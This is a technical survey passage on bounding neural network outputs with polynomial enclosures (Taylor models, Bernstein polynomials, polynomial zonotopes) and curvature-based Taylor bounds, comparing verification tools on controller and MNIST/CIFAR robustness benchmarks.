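Straight lines cannot represent how the curvature of one neuron cancels the curvature of another. On the example network h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x) with |x| ≤ 0.5, every method that encloses each neuron in a convex region therefore gives an upper bound of at least 1.047, while the true maximum is 0.924. With a parabola instead of a line for each neuron, the x² terms can cancel in the sum just as the slopes do. Several tools work this way, mostly on small networks that control vehicles or other machines.

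### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial in the inputs and I is an interval, called the remainder. The difference f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in the region. To build one for the first neuron of h, expand tanh around 1 and let Taylor's theorem supply the error:

tanh(1 + x) = 0.7616 + 0.4200x − 0.3199x² + (σ‴(ξ)/6)x³,

where ξ lies somewhere between 1 and 1 + x. For |x| ≤ 0.1, the third derivative is at most 0.663, so the remainder is within ±0.00011. The second neuron gives 0.7616 + 0.8399x − 1.2794x² with a remainder of ±0.00089. Taylor models add term by term, and their intervals add too:

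h(x) ∈ 0.7616 + 0.6397x² + [−0.0011, 0.0011].

The linear terms cancel, and the two quadratic terms add up to the 0.64x² that straight lines could not represent. The upper bound is 0.7691, about 0.0005 above the true maximum. The table shows the gap for other degrees, with the Taylor remainder computed by interval arithmetic.

| Gap of the upper bound on h | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned straight lines | 0.0058 | 0.123 |
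| Taylor models of degree 1 | 0.0079 | 0.222 |
| Taylor models of degree 2 | 0.0005 | 0.358 |
| Taylor models of degree 3 | 0.0001 | 0.121 |

At ε = 0.5, going from degree 1 to degree 2 makes the bound worse. The second neuron's pre-activation interval is [0, 2], and the third derivative of tanh is −2 at zero, so Taylor's theorem gives a remainder of ±0.333. Most of the looseness here comes from this error formula, since the parabola is never more than 0.102 from the curve. With the smallest valid remainders, the upper bound on h would be 0.973, below the limit of 1.047 for convex enclosures.

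A small remainder also doesn't guarantee a small gap, because the tool still has to find the maximum of the polynomial. This is easy for h, but for the second neuron alone, interval arithmetic bounds 0.84x and −1.28x² separately and adds their largest values, which overestimates the maximum by 1.28ε². Unless the tool maximises the polynomial more accurately, the convergence order falls back to two.

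### From one layer to the next

Suppose the output of h, with ε = 0.1, is the input to another tanh neuron. Write it as 0.7616 + v, where v = 0.6397x² + e and e lies within ±0.0011. Expanding tanh around 0.7616 gives

tanh(0.7616 + v) ≈ 0.6420 + 0.5878v − 0.3774v².

Squaring v produces the term 0.4092x⁴, which exceeds the chosen degree of two. The tool truncates the polynomial by deleting this term and adding the term's range, scaled by its coefficient, to the remainder. It also adds the products that contain e to the remainder. The result is 0.6420 + 0.3760x² with a remainder of about ±0.0007. Without truncation, the degree would double at every layer.

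Truncation replaces a known function of x with an unknown number in an interval. The error e also depends on x, but the next layer receives only its range. If two later neurons pass e on with opposite signs, the true errors cancel, but their intervals still add.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, trace this growth for a second-order sigmoid neuron. If the pre-activation has polynomial p and remainder I, and the expansion around a has error I_σ, the new remainder is

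½σ″(a)(2 · range(p) · I + I²) + (σ′(a) − aσ″(a)) · I + I_σ.

(The printed formula omits the factor ½.) They identify range(p) as a major contributor, because the tool encloses the polynomial's values in a box, which may fit badly. Repeated boxing causes the wrapping effect. For example, rotating the square [−1, 1]² by 45° and enclosing it in an upright square increases the half-width from 1 to 1.41. Repeating both steps increases it to 2, although two 45° rotations alone would map the original square onto itself.

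Verisig 2.0 counters the growth in two ways. Preconditioning rotates the coordinates so that the linear part of the Taylor model lines up with the axes before the tool computes the activations. When the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the model's total range, the tool also applies shrink wrapping, which replaces the model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder and represents the uncertainty with new variables. The tool uses a box as the new model, which discards the state's dependence on the original inputs, so later steps can't use it.

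Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, postpone the boxing instead. The linear part of each layer multiplies an incoming remainder I₁ by a matrix Q₁W₁, where W₁ contains the weights and Q₁ the linear coefficients of the neurons' polynomials. POLAR stores the interval and the matrix separately, multiplies the matrices from layer to layer, and evaluates

Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I₁

only at the end. In the rotation example, this gives the correct half-width of 1. Huang and colleagues call the stored pairs symbolic remainders. The nonlinear terms still need an ordinary interval at each layer, and the running time grows with the square of the number of layers instead of linearly.

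### Taylor or Bernstein polynomials

The Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for |z| below π/2 ≈ 1.57. On a wider interval, a higher degree makes the polynomial worse. Bernstein polynomials avoid this. To build one of degree k on [l, u], take the activation's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points and blend them. With w = u − l and s = (z − l)/w,

Bₖ(z) = Σ σ(l + iw/k) · C(k, i) sⁱ(1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

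where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so Bₖ is always an average of the sampled values. For k = 1 it is the chord. The construction needs no derivatives and therefore also works for ReLU.

The table gives the largest distance between tanh and each polynomial, with the Taylor polynomials expanded at the midpoint.

| Degree | Taylor, [0.9, 1.1] | Bernstein, [0.9, 1.1] | Taylor, [−3, 3] | Bernstein, [−3, 3] |
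|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.000003 | 0.0011 | 7.0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0006 | 25 | 0.27 |

The Taylor polynomials are far better on the short interval but useless on the long one, where the Bernstein polynomials are also loose. On [−3, 3], a Bernstein cubic with an error of ±0.33 gives a band 0.66 wide, about the same as the 0.645 gap between CROWN's two lines.

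Bernstein polynomials improve slowly as their degree k increases because they reproduce lines but not parabolas. For z² on [l, u], the Bernstein polynomial is z² + (z − l)(u − z)/k. For an activation with curvature at most κ on an interval of width w, the error is at most κw²/(8k), which is the chord's error bound divided by k. At a fixed degree, the error shrinks only as w², while a Taylor polynomial's error shrinks as wᵏ⁺¹.

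To get a sound remainder for these polynomials, POLAR compares Bₖ with the activation at m sample points, takes the largest difference, and adds Lw/m, where L is the activation's Lipschitz constant. This bounds the error on the whole interval because every z lies within w/(2m) of a sample, and neither curve can change by more than L times that distance. But the added margin shrinks only in proportion to w, so on short intervals it can exceed the actual error. POLAR therefore tries both kinds of polynomial for each activation and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after substitution.

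A polynomial that fits the activation more closely can still give a worse result after substitution, so the comparison has to be made after substitution. Huang and colleagues give an example with two cubics for the sigmoid, whose remainders are 0.00027 and 0.00048 wide. They report that substituting the same Taylor model into both gives a remainder of about ±0.047 for the closer cubic and ±0.025 for the other. However, their own arithmetic rules give about ±0.026 for the closer cubic, so it still does worse, but only slightly.

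ReachNN, which Chao Huang and others published in 2019, approximates the whole controller with a single Bernstein polynomial in all its inputs, rather than working layer by layer. It bounds the approximation error with samples and a Lipschitz constant of the network. No error builds up between layers, but the samples must cover the input region. Ten points per input means 100 samples for two inputs and a million for six.

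*BERN-NN* (2022) works layer by layer, bounding each neuron above and below with a Bernstein polynomial. The value of such a polynomial is always a weighted average of its coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. For example, x² on [−0.5, 0.5] has the coefficients 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, which give the exact upper bound but a lower bound of −0.25, when the true minimum is 0. Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues note in *BERN-NN-IBF* that memory grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the degree grows exponentially with depth. Three layers of quadratics give degree 8, and a polynomial of degree 8 in each of six inputs has 9⁶ = 531,441 coefficients. *BERN-NN-IBF* stores the polynomials more compactly. Both tools target ReLU networks, so their results are limited evidence about tanh or sigmoid networks.

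### Polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these factors. With a single factor α, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can match. Polynomial zonotopes can therefore be non-convex and follow the inward curve of a banana-shaped reachable set. They also preserve dependence between neurons, because neurons that depend on the same α continue to share it.

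Niklas Kochdumper and others applied these sets to neural networks in a 2023 paper. They replaced each activation with a quadratic and added its approximation error as a new factor, independent of all the others. In the example network, the result has the same form as a second-order Taylor model, in which the x² terms of the two neurons combine and only the errors add up.

The number of terms grows quickly if the tool keeps them all. Squaring a sum of 20 terms gives up to 210 different products, and squaring the result gives up to 8,855. To keep the set manageable, a tool has to merge small terms into independent intervals, which loses information in the same way as truncation. Sharifi and Fazlyab point out that the curved shape also makes it harder to check whether the set touches an obstacle. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) add in *POLAR-Express* that the factors are not the variables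 that describe the system's initial state. A Taylor model in those variables encloses the state reached from each starting point, whereas a polynomial zonotope encloses only the set of all reached states.

### Do existing tools stop at second order?

POLAR can use more than second-order information about individual neurons, although Entesari and Fazlyab claim that no earlier method does. Huang and colleagues ran it with polynomials of degree two, three and four. At degree four, a Taylor model uses the first four derivatives of the activation at the centre and a bound on the fifth.

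The claim is more accurate for derivatives of the network as a whole, since none of these tools bounds the network's own third derivatives. But the polynomials contain nearly the same information. In a network with one hidden layer, the neurons' Taylor polynomials add up to the Taylor polynomial of the whole network, so the coefficient 0.6397 above is exactly ½h″(0). By the chain rule, this would also hold in deeper networks if the tool expanded each activation at the value it receives from the centre of the input region. Verisig 2.0 instead expands at the midpoint of the pre-activation interval, which changes the coefficients slightly. For the second-layer neuron above, the midpoint is 0.7648 rather than 0.7616. The error differs more, because neuron-by-neuron tools accumulate it at every layer, while an expansion of the whole network has a single remainder to bound.

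Huang and colleagues also measured how much a higher degree helps, using a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller with three layers of 64 neurons. The table gives the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 control steps. The last column is for Taylor models without symbolic remainders or Bernstein polynomials.

| Radius of the initial set | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 3, plain |
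|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00012 | 0.000065 | 0.000062 | 0.00052 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.00022 | 0.00019 | 0.0018 |
| 0.2 | Failed | 0.0016 | 0.00081 | 0.0090 |
| 0.4 | Failed | Failed | 0.037 | Failed |

At the smallest radius, raising the degree to three roughly halves the remainder, and raising it to four reduces it almost no further. Errors other than the cut-off terms must dominate there, because doubling the radius only triples the width of the degree-four remainder, while the cut-off terms alone would make it 32 times as wide. Symbolic remainders help more than a higher degree at the smallest radius, and account for the whole eightfold improvement over plain degree-three models. At the largest radius, only degree four with both refinements finished all 50 steps. Some of the benefit may come from outside the network, since the same kind of Taylor model also describes the quadrotor's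 motion between control steps.

Degree four took only 17% longer than degree two at the smallest radius. Running time depends more on the number of variables. A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have up to C(n + k, k) terms. With 12 variables, the maximum is 91 terms at degree two and 1,820 at degree four. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is 308,505 at degree two and about 81 million at degree three. These tools are therefore practical for controllers with few inputs but not for image classifiers.

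### Results on controllers

In a control loop, the network's output changes the state, which is the network's next input. Losing track of how the output depends on the state can cause more error than a loose bound on the network. Suppose the state x starts in [−1, 1], the controller outputs u = 0.5x, and the next state is x − u. The true range halves at every step. A tool that passes on only the range of u computes [−1, 1] − [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5], and after ten steps its interval is about ±58 instead of about ±0.001. A Taylor model subtracts 0.5x from x and gets 0.5x, which has the correct range.

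This explains much of the comparison by Wang and colleagues, whose tool POLAR-Express is a faster successor to POLAR. For each tool, the table counts the benchmarks with only sigmoid or tanh activations on which it proved or disproved that the system meets its specification. The last column gives the time each tool took on an adaptive cruise controller with three layers of 20 tanh neurons.

| Tool | Enclosure used for the network | Decided | Cruise controller |
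|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | 17 of 17 | 2.8 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | 13 of 17 | 1,980 s |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 13 of 16 | 3.7 s |
| RINO | Intervals | 12 of 17 | 10.1 s |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | 10 of 16 | Undecided |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | Linear bounds, reduced to intervals | 2 of 17 | Undecided |
| NNV | Star sets | 0 of 17 | Undecided |

In this setup, α,β-CROWN passes only an interval to Flow*, the tool that computes the system's motion, so the dependence of the network's output on the state is lost at every step. Its poor result therefore does not show that polynomials bound each neuron more tightly than lines do. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes a similar loss when a tool converts between Taylor models and zonotopes in each control cycle.

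CORA's count also needs a caveat because Wang and colleagues found that its reachable sets missed simulated trajectories on the 12-variable quadrotor, so the sets were unsound. On another benchmark, its results differed from those of the other tools. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for every tool, including their own, although they report tuning each tool for each benchmark.

The same type of enclosure can perform very differently depending on how a tool handles remainders. Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig 2.0 with the original Verisig, which also propagates Taylor models but lacks preconditioning and shrink wrapping. Of 17 tanh and sigmoid controllers, Verisig 2.0 verified 16 and the original verified 11. ReachNN*, a GPU version of ReachNN, verified nine of the 13 it could be applied to. On one sigmoid controller with four state variables, ReachNN* took 13,402 seconds and Verisig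 2.0 took 50. But Verisig 2.0 failed on the 12-variable quadrotor. Huang and colleagues report that it took more than five hours for the first three steps, and that its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. POLAR finished 50 steps in 1,271 seconds.

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a category for neural network control systems. In the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe four tools applied to 12 benchmarks, and stress that they do not aim to rank the tools. The previous edition, the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), covered five tools on the same benchmarks. Of the 2026 tools, only CORA uses polynomial enclosures for the network itself. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds symbolically with Taylor models of the motion, which avoids the loss that affected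 α,β-CROWN in the earlier comparison. The fourth tool, immrax, also uses CROWN's linear bounds, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses slightly different systems. Neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig 2.0 took part, so the 2026 competition did not test higher-degree Taylor models inside the network.

Sharifi and Fazlyab compared methods on networks without a control loop, which removes the effect of the motion. They used small tanh networks with random weights. Their own method expands the whole network to first order and splits the input region until the bound is within 0.01 of the true maximum in each of 16 directions. The runtimes, which are presumably in seconds like those elsewhere in their paper, were:

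| Hidden layers | Zonotopes | Taylor models (Verisig 2.0) | Polynomial zonotopes | Whole-network expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 47.5 |

Sharifi and Fazlyab describe their enclosures as tight even on the harder networks, but they show this only in plots and don't report areas or widths. On the three-layer network, their method took about 280 times as long as polynomial zonotopes and 365 times as long as Taylor models. Each extra layer multiplied its runtime by at least 25, compared with about 2.5 for Taylor models.

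## Gradient expansions with a bound on curvature

The whole-network expansion in that last comparison applies Taylor's theorem once, to the function f from input to output, instead of once per neuron. For an input x = x₀ + δ, the theorem gives

f(x) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·δ + ½ δᵀ∇²f(ξ)δ,

where ξ is some point between x₀ and x. The gradient at the centre is exact, so slopes can cancel between neurons at any depth. The unknown part is the Hessian at ξ. If κ is a curvature constant, meaning that the norm of the Hessian never exceeds κ on the input set, the last term is at most ½κ‖δ‖².

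### From the expansion to a bound

On a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the gradient Taylor bound is

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + ‖∇f(x₀)‖ε + ½κε².

Adding the two maxima loses nothing, because a step of length ε along the gradient attains both. On a box with n inputs, the gradient term becomes a sum of absolute values. The corners lie √n · ε from the centre, so the curvature term gains a factor of n:

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + ε Σ|∂ⱼf(x₀)| + ½κnε².

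For an MNIST image, that factor is 784.

The Lipschitz bound on the ball is f(x₀) + Lε. Comparing the two shows that the gradient bound is lower when

ε < 2(L − ‖∇f(x₀)‖)/κ.

Sharifi and Fazlyab prove this condition and a version for boxes, in which the right-hand side is also divided by n and both L and the gradient norm refer to the largest change in any coordinate. In the example network h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x), the gradient at the centre is zero. With LipSDP's constant of 2 and a global curvature constant of 4.62, the gradient bound is tighter than the Lipschitz bound up to a radius of 0.87. At ε = 0.1, the gradient gives an upper bound of 0.785 and LipSDP's constant gives 0.962. A good local Lipschitz constant can reverse the ranking, since the exact one gives 0.776 at the same radius.

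The gradient bound has convergence order two even if κ is a crude global estimate. One step of length ε along the gradient takes f to at least f(x₀) + ‖∇f(x₀)‖ε − ½κε², so on a ball of radius ε the bound exceeds the true maximum by at most κε². A Lipschitz bound with a fixed global constant usually has order one. Linear relaxation also has order two, so which of the two is tighter depends on the constants.

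Sharifi and Fazlyab stress that their bound preserves the network's value and gradient at the centre, whereas CROWN's lines generally match neither. They illustrate this with tanh(x₁ − 2x₂) over a box of inputs. However, matching the function at the centre does not make the bound on its maximum tight. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the gradient term is 3 and the curvature term is 3.85, so their upper bound is 6.85. CROWN's upper line gives 1.64, and tanh never exceeds 1. With only one neuron, there are no contributions from different neurons to cancel, so the expansion has no advantage to offset its large curvature term.

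Moving the expansion point can tighten the bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab shift the point from the centre towards the corner where the bound is largest, and give a formula for a shift that never makes the bound worse. For the single neuron tanh(1 + 2x) with |x| ≤ 0.5, expanding at the centre gives a bound of 1.566. The largest shift the formula allows is 0.136, which lowers the bound to 1.254. The true maximum is 0.964. On h the formula allows no shift, because the gradient at the centre is zero.

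### The Hessian of a whole network

To find κ, start with one neuron. If a = σ(z), the chain rule gives

∇²a = σ″(z) ∇z∇zᵀ + σ′(z) ∇²z.

The first term is the neuron's own bend, and the second passes on the curvature of earlier layers. Unrolling this through the network gives a sum over all hidden neurons:

∇²f = Σⱼ (∂f/∂aⱼ) σ″(zⱼ) ∇zⱼ∇zⱼᵀ.

Each neuron bends the output only in the direction that changes its pre-activation. The size of the bend depends on the neuron's curvature and on how strongly its output affects f. In h, the two contributions at x = 0 are −1.28 and 2.56, which add up to 1.28.

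Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived this formula and used it to bound the curvature of deep networks, which they believed nobody had done before. Suppose |σ′| ≤ p and |σ″| ≤ q everywhere. For a network with m layers, their bound is

κ = q Σₖ rₖ² max(vₖ), summed over the hidden layers k = 1, …, m − 1.

The number rₖ bounds how fast layer k's pre-activations can change with the input. It starts at r₁ = ‖W₁‖, and then rₖ = p‖Wₖ‖rₖ₋₁. The vector vₖ bounds the effect of each neuron in layer k on the output. Starting from the absolute values of the last layer's weights, vₘ₋₁ = |Wₘ|, we compute it backwards through the layers with vₖ = p vₖ₊₁|Wₖ₊₁|. The calculation uses only matrix products and norms.

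This bound deteriorates with depth faster than the product bound on the Lipschitz constant, because it contains rₖ squared. In a chain with one neuron per layer, every weight equal to 2 and p = 1, each extra layer doubles the Lipschitz estimate but multiplies the curvature estimate by about four. Singla and Feizi compared their bound with the largest Hessian eigenvalue found at any test image, and the gap grew much wider as they added layers.

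### A certificate from convexity

Singla and Feizi did not use the gradient Taylor bound directly. Their question was how far an input x₀ lies from the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. Let f be the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one, so that the boundary is f(x) = 0. For any number η, the minimum over all x of

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)

is a lower bound on half the squared distance, because the second term vanishes on the boundary. Finding this minimum is hard in general. But the expression has Hessian I + η∇²f, which has no negative eigenvalue if |η| ≤ 1/κ. For such η the expression is convex, and gradient descent finds its global minimum. The method then searches for the η that gives the largest distance. A loose κ leaves a narrow range of η to search, which makes the certificate small.

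If the minimiser for the best η lies on the boundary, it is the closest boundary point and the certificate is exact. The same idea can find the exact worst input within a ball, which is the reachability problem, when the gradient is large compared with κ times the radius. On MNIST networks trained to have low curvature, Singla and Feizi found the provably worst input within radius 0.5 for every image they tested. On ordinary networks, they succeeded for 5% of images when the network had one hidden layer and for none when it had two or three.

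They also compared average certified radii with CROWN's, using 150 correctly classified MNIST images and sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 1 | Curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.195 | 0.0045 |
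| 3 | Curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Even without the curvature penalty, the curvature certificate gives a larger radius than CROWN on a network with one hidden layer. With three hidden layers, CROWN's radius is 43 times as large as the curvature certificate's. Adding the penalty reverses this and lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, but it trains the network to reduce the quantity on which the curvature certificate depends. The comparison also predates α-CROWN, which tunes the lines used in the relaxation.

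### Composing curvature constants

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build κ up one layer at a time. If g feeds into f, the derivative of the combined function is the product of two derivatives. When the input moves, either factor can change, which gives

κ(f∘g) ≤ L(f) κ(g) + κ(f) L(g)².

The first term is the curvature of g multiplied by L(f). The second is the curvature of f multiplied by L(g) twice, because g stretches both the distance between two inputs and the derivative. For a hidden layer σ(Wx), a valid constant is q‖W‖ times the length of the longest row of W. The recursion takes its Lipschitz constants from LipLT.

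This approach also covers residual connections, convolutions and vector outputs. It only requires the activation's slope to be Lipschitz, so it applies to ELU with the usual parameter of 1, even though ELU's second derivative jumps at zero. On a six-layer MNIST network, Entesari and colleagues put their κ into Singla and Feizi's certificate and obtained larger radii than with the original κ. They had trained that network with a curvature penalty, so the result does not show how the two bounds compare on networks trained without one.

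They replace the search over η with a formula. If f is now the wrong label's score minus the correct one's, so that f(x₀) is negative, setting the gradient Taylor bound to zero and solving for ε gives the certified radius

ε = (−‖∇f(x₀)‖ + √(‖∇f(x₀)‖² − 2κf(x₀))) / κ.

With f(x₀) = −1, a gradient norm of 1 and κ = 4, the certified radius is 0.5. A Lipschitz bound would certify this radius only if L ≤ 2. When κ is very large, the radius is roughly √(2|f(x₀)|/κ), so overestimating κ by a factor of 100 shrinks the radius by a factor of about ten.

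The expansion compares points only with the centre, so κ only has to hold for pairs that include the centre. Entesari and colleagues define an anchored constant by fixing one point in each pair. For tanh, the global Lipschitz constant is 1, but a line from the point at z = 2 to any other point on the curve has a slope of at most 0.582. Anchoring lowered both the Lipschitz and the curvature estimates for MNIST networks with three to six layers.

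Sharifi and Fazlyab restrict the estimate to the input region instead, as in local LipLT. With Lₖ a local LipLT constant for the map from the input to layer k's pre-activations, and qⱼ the largest |σ″| on neuron j's pre-activation interval, their bound is

κ = Σₖ Lₖ² maxⱼ qⱼ|∂f/∂aⱼ|,

where the maximum runs over layer k's neurons and uses an upper bound on each |∂f/∂aⱼ|. Keeping qⱼ inside the maximum prevents one neuron's large output weight from being multiplied by a different neuron's curvature.

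### What signs and locality are worth

All three deep-network bounds are loose partly because they multiply norms. They also use the triangle inequality, which adds the layers' contributions even when one layer bends the output up and another bends it down. The resulting κ then stands for upward curvature of that size in every direction, even where the output curves downward, which would lower the maximum.

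For a network with one hidden layer, a tool can avoid most of this loss. The Hessian is Σ cⱼσ″(zⱼ)wⱼwⱼᵀ, where cⱼ is the output weight and wⱼ the vector of input weights, and only σ″(zⱼ) depends on x. Replacing each cⱼσ″(zⱼ) with its largest possible value gives a matrix M that bounds the Hessian from above, and using the smallest values gives a matrix N that bounds it from below. Singla and Feizi used the global range of σ″ for this, and Sharifi and Fazlyab used its range on each neuron's interval.

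On h, the first hidden neuron contributes 2σ″(1 + x) to the second derivative and the second contributes −4σ″(1 + 2x). The table gives the resulting upper bounds:

| How the curvature is bounded | κ or M, ε = 0.1 | Bound, ε = 0.1 | κ or M, ε = 0.5 | Bound, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms of the two layers | 7.70 | 0.8001 | 7.70 | 1.7238 |
| Neuron by neuron, global | 4.62 | 0.7847 | 4.62 | 1.3389 |
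| Neuron by neuron, local without signs | 4.37 | 0.7834 | 4.62 | 1.3389 |
| Neuron by neuron, local with signs | 1.82 | 0.7707 | 2.42 | 1.0647 |
| Exact largest second derivative | 1.57 | 0.7695 | 1.62 | 0.9647 |
| True maximum | | 0.7686 | | 0.9242 |

Singla and Feizi's deep-network formula and the basic compositional bound both give the value in the first row, which is the largest output weight, 2, times ‖W₁‖² = 5, or 10. The individual neurons' coefficients are only 2 and 4.

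Neither signs nor locality helps much alone. The global range of σ″ for tanh is symmetric, from −0.770 to 0.770, so signs make no difference to a global bound. Locality without signs helps little because both neurons remain strongly curved near the centre. Using both establishes that the first neuron bends downwards throughout the region, so its contribution reduces M. In tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), both terms bend downwards for |x| ≤ 0.5, and the signed bound is exact at 1.523, compared with 1.716 without signs.

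At ε = 0.1, the signed local bound is also below 0.7744, the best that any method enclosing each neuron separately in a convex region can achieve. At ε = 0.5, that limit is 1.0470, and the signed local bound is slightly above it. The gradient bound is therefore better than tuned lines on the small region but worse on the large one.

Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the signed bound's gap from 0.0021 to 0.0003, a factor of about seven, close to the factor of eight expected for order three. The range of each σ″(zⱼ) narrows in proportion to ε, so M and N approach the same matrix, the Hessian at the centre. The gap on a ball is at most ½‖M − N‖ε², so it shrinks as ε³. A method that bounds only second derivatives can therefore reach order three if the network has one hidden layer, the signed matrices are local and the quadratic is maximised exactly. With the single number κ, the order is generally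 two. Entesari and Fazlyab reach deeper networks by computing the Hessian itself at the centre.

Maximising ∇f(x₀)·δ + ½δᵀMδ over a ball requires only a one-variable search. Maximising it over a box is much harder, so Sharifi and Fazlyab enclose the box in a ball. This can loosen the bound on the linear term. For example, with two inputs and gradient (1, 0), its maximum grows from ε to 1.41ε. On small boxes, the simpler formula with κ may therefore give a tighter bound.

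### Splitting with a better bound

Sharifi and Fazlyab tested the gradient bound inside branch and bound, using the smaller of the gradient and Lipschitz upper bounds on every box. A short step along the gradient also gives a guaranteed lower bound on the maximum that is never below the value at the centre, so the upper and lower bounds can meet sooner.

Their main test was a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Its tanh controller imitates a conventional controller that steers around two spherical obstacles. They also timed the Lipschitz estimators on this tanh controller. The baseline was ReachLipBnB, and all the results below are for a tolerance of 0.01.

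| Bound on each box | Source of the constants | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz (ReachLipBnB) | LipSDP | 4.89 million | 678 s |
| Gradient | Plain product | 1.67 million | 711 s |
| Gradient | Local LipLT | 0.93 million | 386 s |
| Gradient | LipSDP | 0.46 million | 181 s |

The headline comparison, between the first and third rows, shows branches reduced fivefold but time by less than half, because each branch took about three times as long. The two methods also used different constants in that comparison. Using LipSDP for both gives a fairer measure of what the gradient contributes, and the gradient bound then needed about a tenth of the branches and 27% of the time. With the plain product, it needed a third of the branches but was slightly slower than ReachLipBnB.

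In the run that Sharifi and Fazlyab plot for this benchmark, ReachLipBnB failed on memory when it exceeded a limit of 20,000 active branches. They do not explain how this failure fits with the 678-second runtime, which may be from an incomplete run. The gradient method proved that the quadrotor avoids the obstacles.

On the quadrotor, LipSDP's better constants took about seven seconds longer to compute than LipLT's but reduced the splitting time by about 200 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, LipSDP was still faster, at 455 seconds compared with 663. These times imply that the tool did not recompute the constants for each box, since even LipLT's 0.16 seconds per box would add up to more than a day. The curvature constant therefore stayed fixed as the boxes shrank, so the search lost most of the benefit of bounding curvature locally.

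The ranking of the estimators reverses on the double integrator because the system is small, with only two state variables. Over five time steps at a tolerance of 0.01, LipLT needed about 670 branches and LipSDP about 630. The total time was 0.53 seconds with LipLT and 1.36 with LipSDP, because computing the LipSDP constants alone took 0.8 seconds. ReachLipBnB needed 1,900 branches and 0.95 seconds. Trying every axis before each split, instead of cutting the longest side, tripled the time without reducing the number of branches.

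For a single time step of the same system, Sharifi and Fazlyab put several bounds into their splitting scheme:

| Bound | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 8.5 | 15.6 s |
| CROWN | 1 | 3.3 s |
| Lipschitz | 4 | 0.12 s |
| Gradient | 3.5 | 0.04 s |

CROWN needed an average of one branch per direction over four directions, compared with 3.5 for the gradient bound, so it was tighter here. The gradient bound was about 80 times faster, but the times probably reflect the software more than the methods. Interval arithmetic took almost two seconds per branch, even though the controller has only 20 hidden neurons and the calculation needs only a few hundred multiplications. Fixed overhead in the verification library would explain this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the gradient bound would remain 80 times faster on a larger network.

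Sharifi and Fazlyab also tested their method on the double integrator against ReachMM, another tool that splits the input set. When each tool ran for about one second, the gradient method gave smaller reachable sets, especially at later time steps.

### Training for low curvature

Because the formulas for κ consist of norms and products of weights, a training procedure can differentiate them. Singla and Feizi add γκ to the usual loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 0.01 and three hidden layers, the share of MNIST images certified at radius 0.5 rose from 0% to 89.6%. They also combined the penalty with adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst inputs that their method finds. At radius 1.58, the combination certified 69.8% of images with one hidden layer and 53.2% with three, while the best interval-based training methods reached about 45% at each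 depth. These radii are Euclidean, which suits the method because the curvature term has no factor of n on a ball.

The penalty also reduces the benefit of computing curvature bounds locally. With one hidden layer, local bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.501 to 0.585 on an ordinary sigmoid network, but only from 1.571 to 1.605 on one trained with γ = 0.01. In deeper networks, Singla and Feizi's simple local version, which used one bound for all neurons, brought no significant improvement.

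Entesari and colleagues applied their own penalty to CIFAR-10. With a six-layer fully connected network, they certified 52.1% of images at radius 36/255 and 29.2% at radius 108/255. The LipLT-based training of Fazlyab and colleagues certified 42.7% and 12.6% at the same radii. The penalty also gave slightly higher accuracy on unperturbed images. On a second architecture, whose layers have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, it raised the certified share at radius 108/255 from 26.5% to 31.6% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 57.2% to 53.2%.

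With such layers, the norms no longer multiply, and κ is at most the sum of the layers' curvature constants. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same simplification to bound the second and third derivatives of a network.

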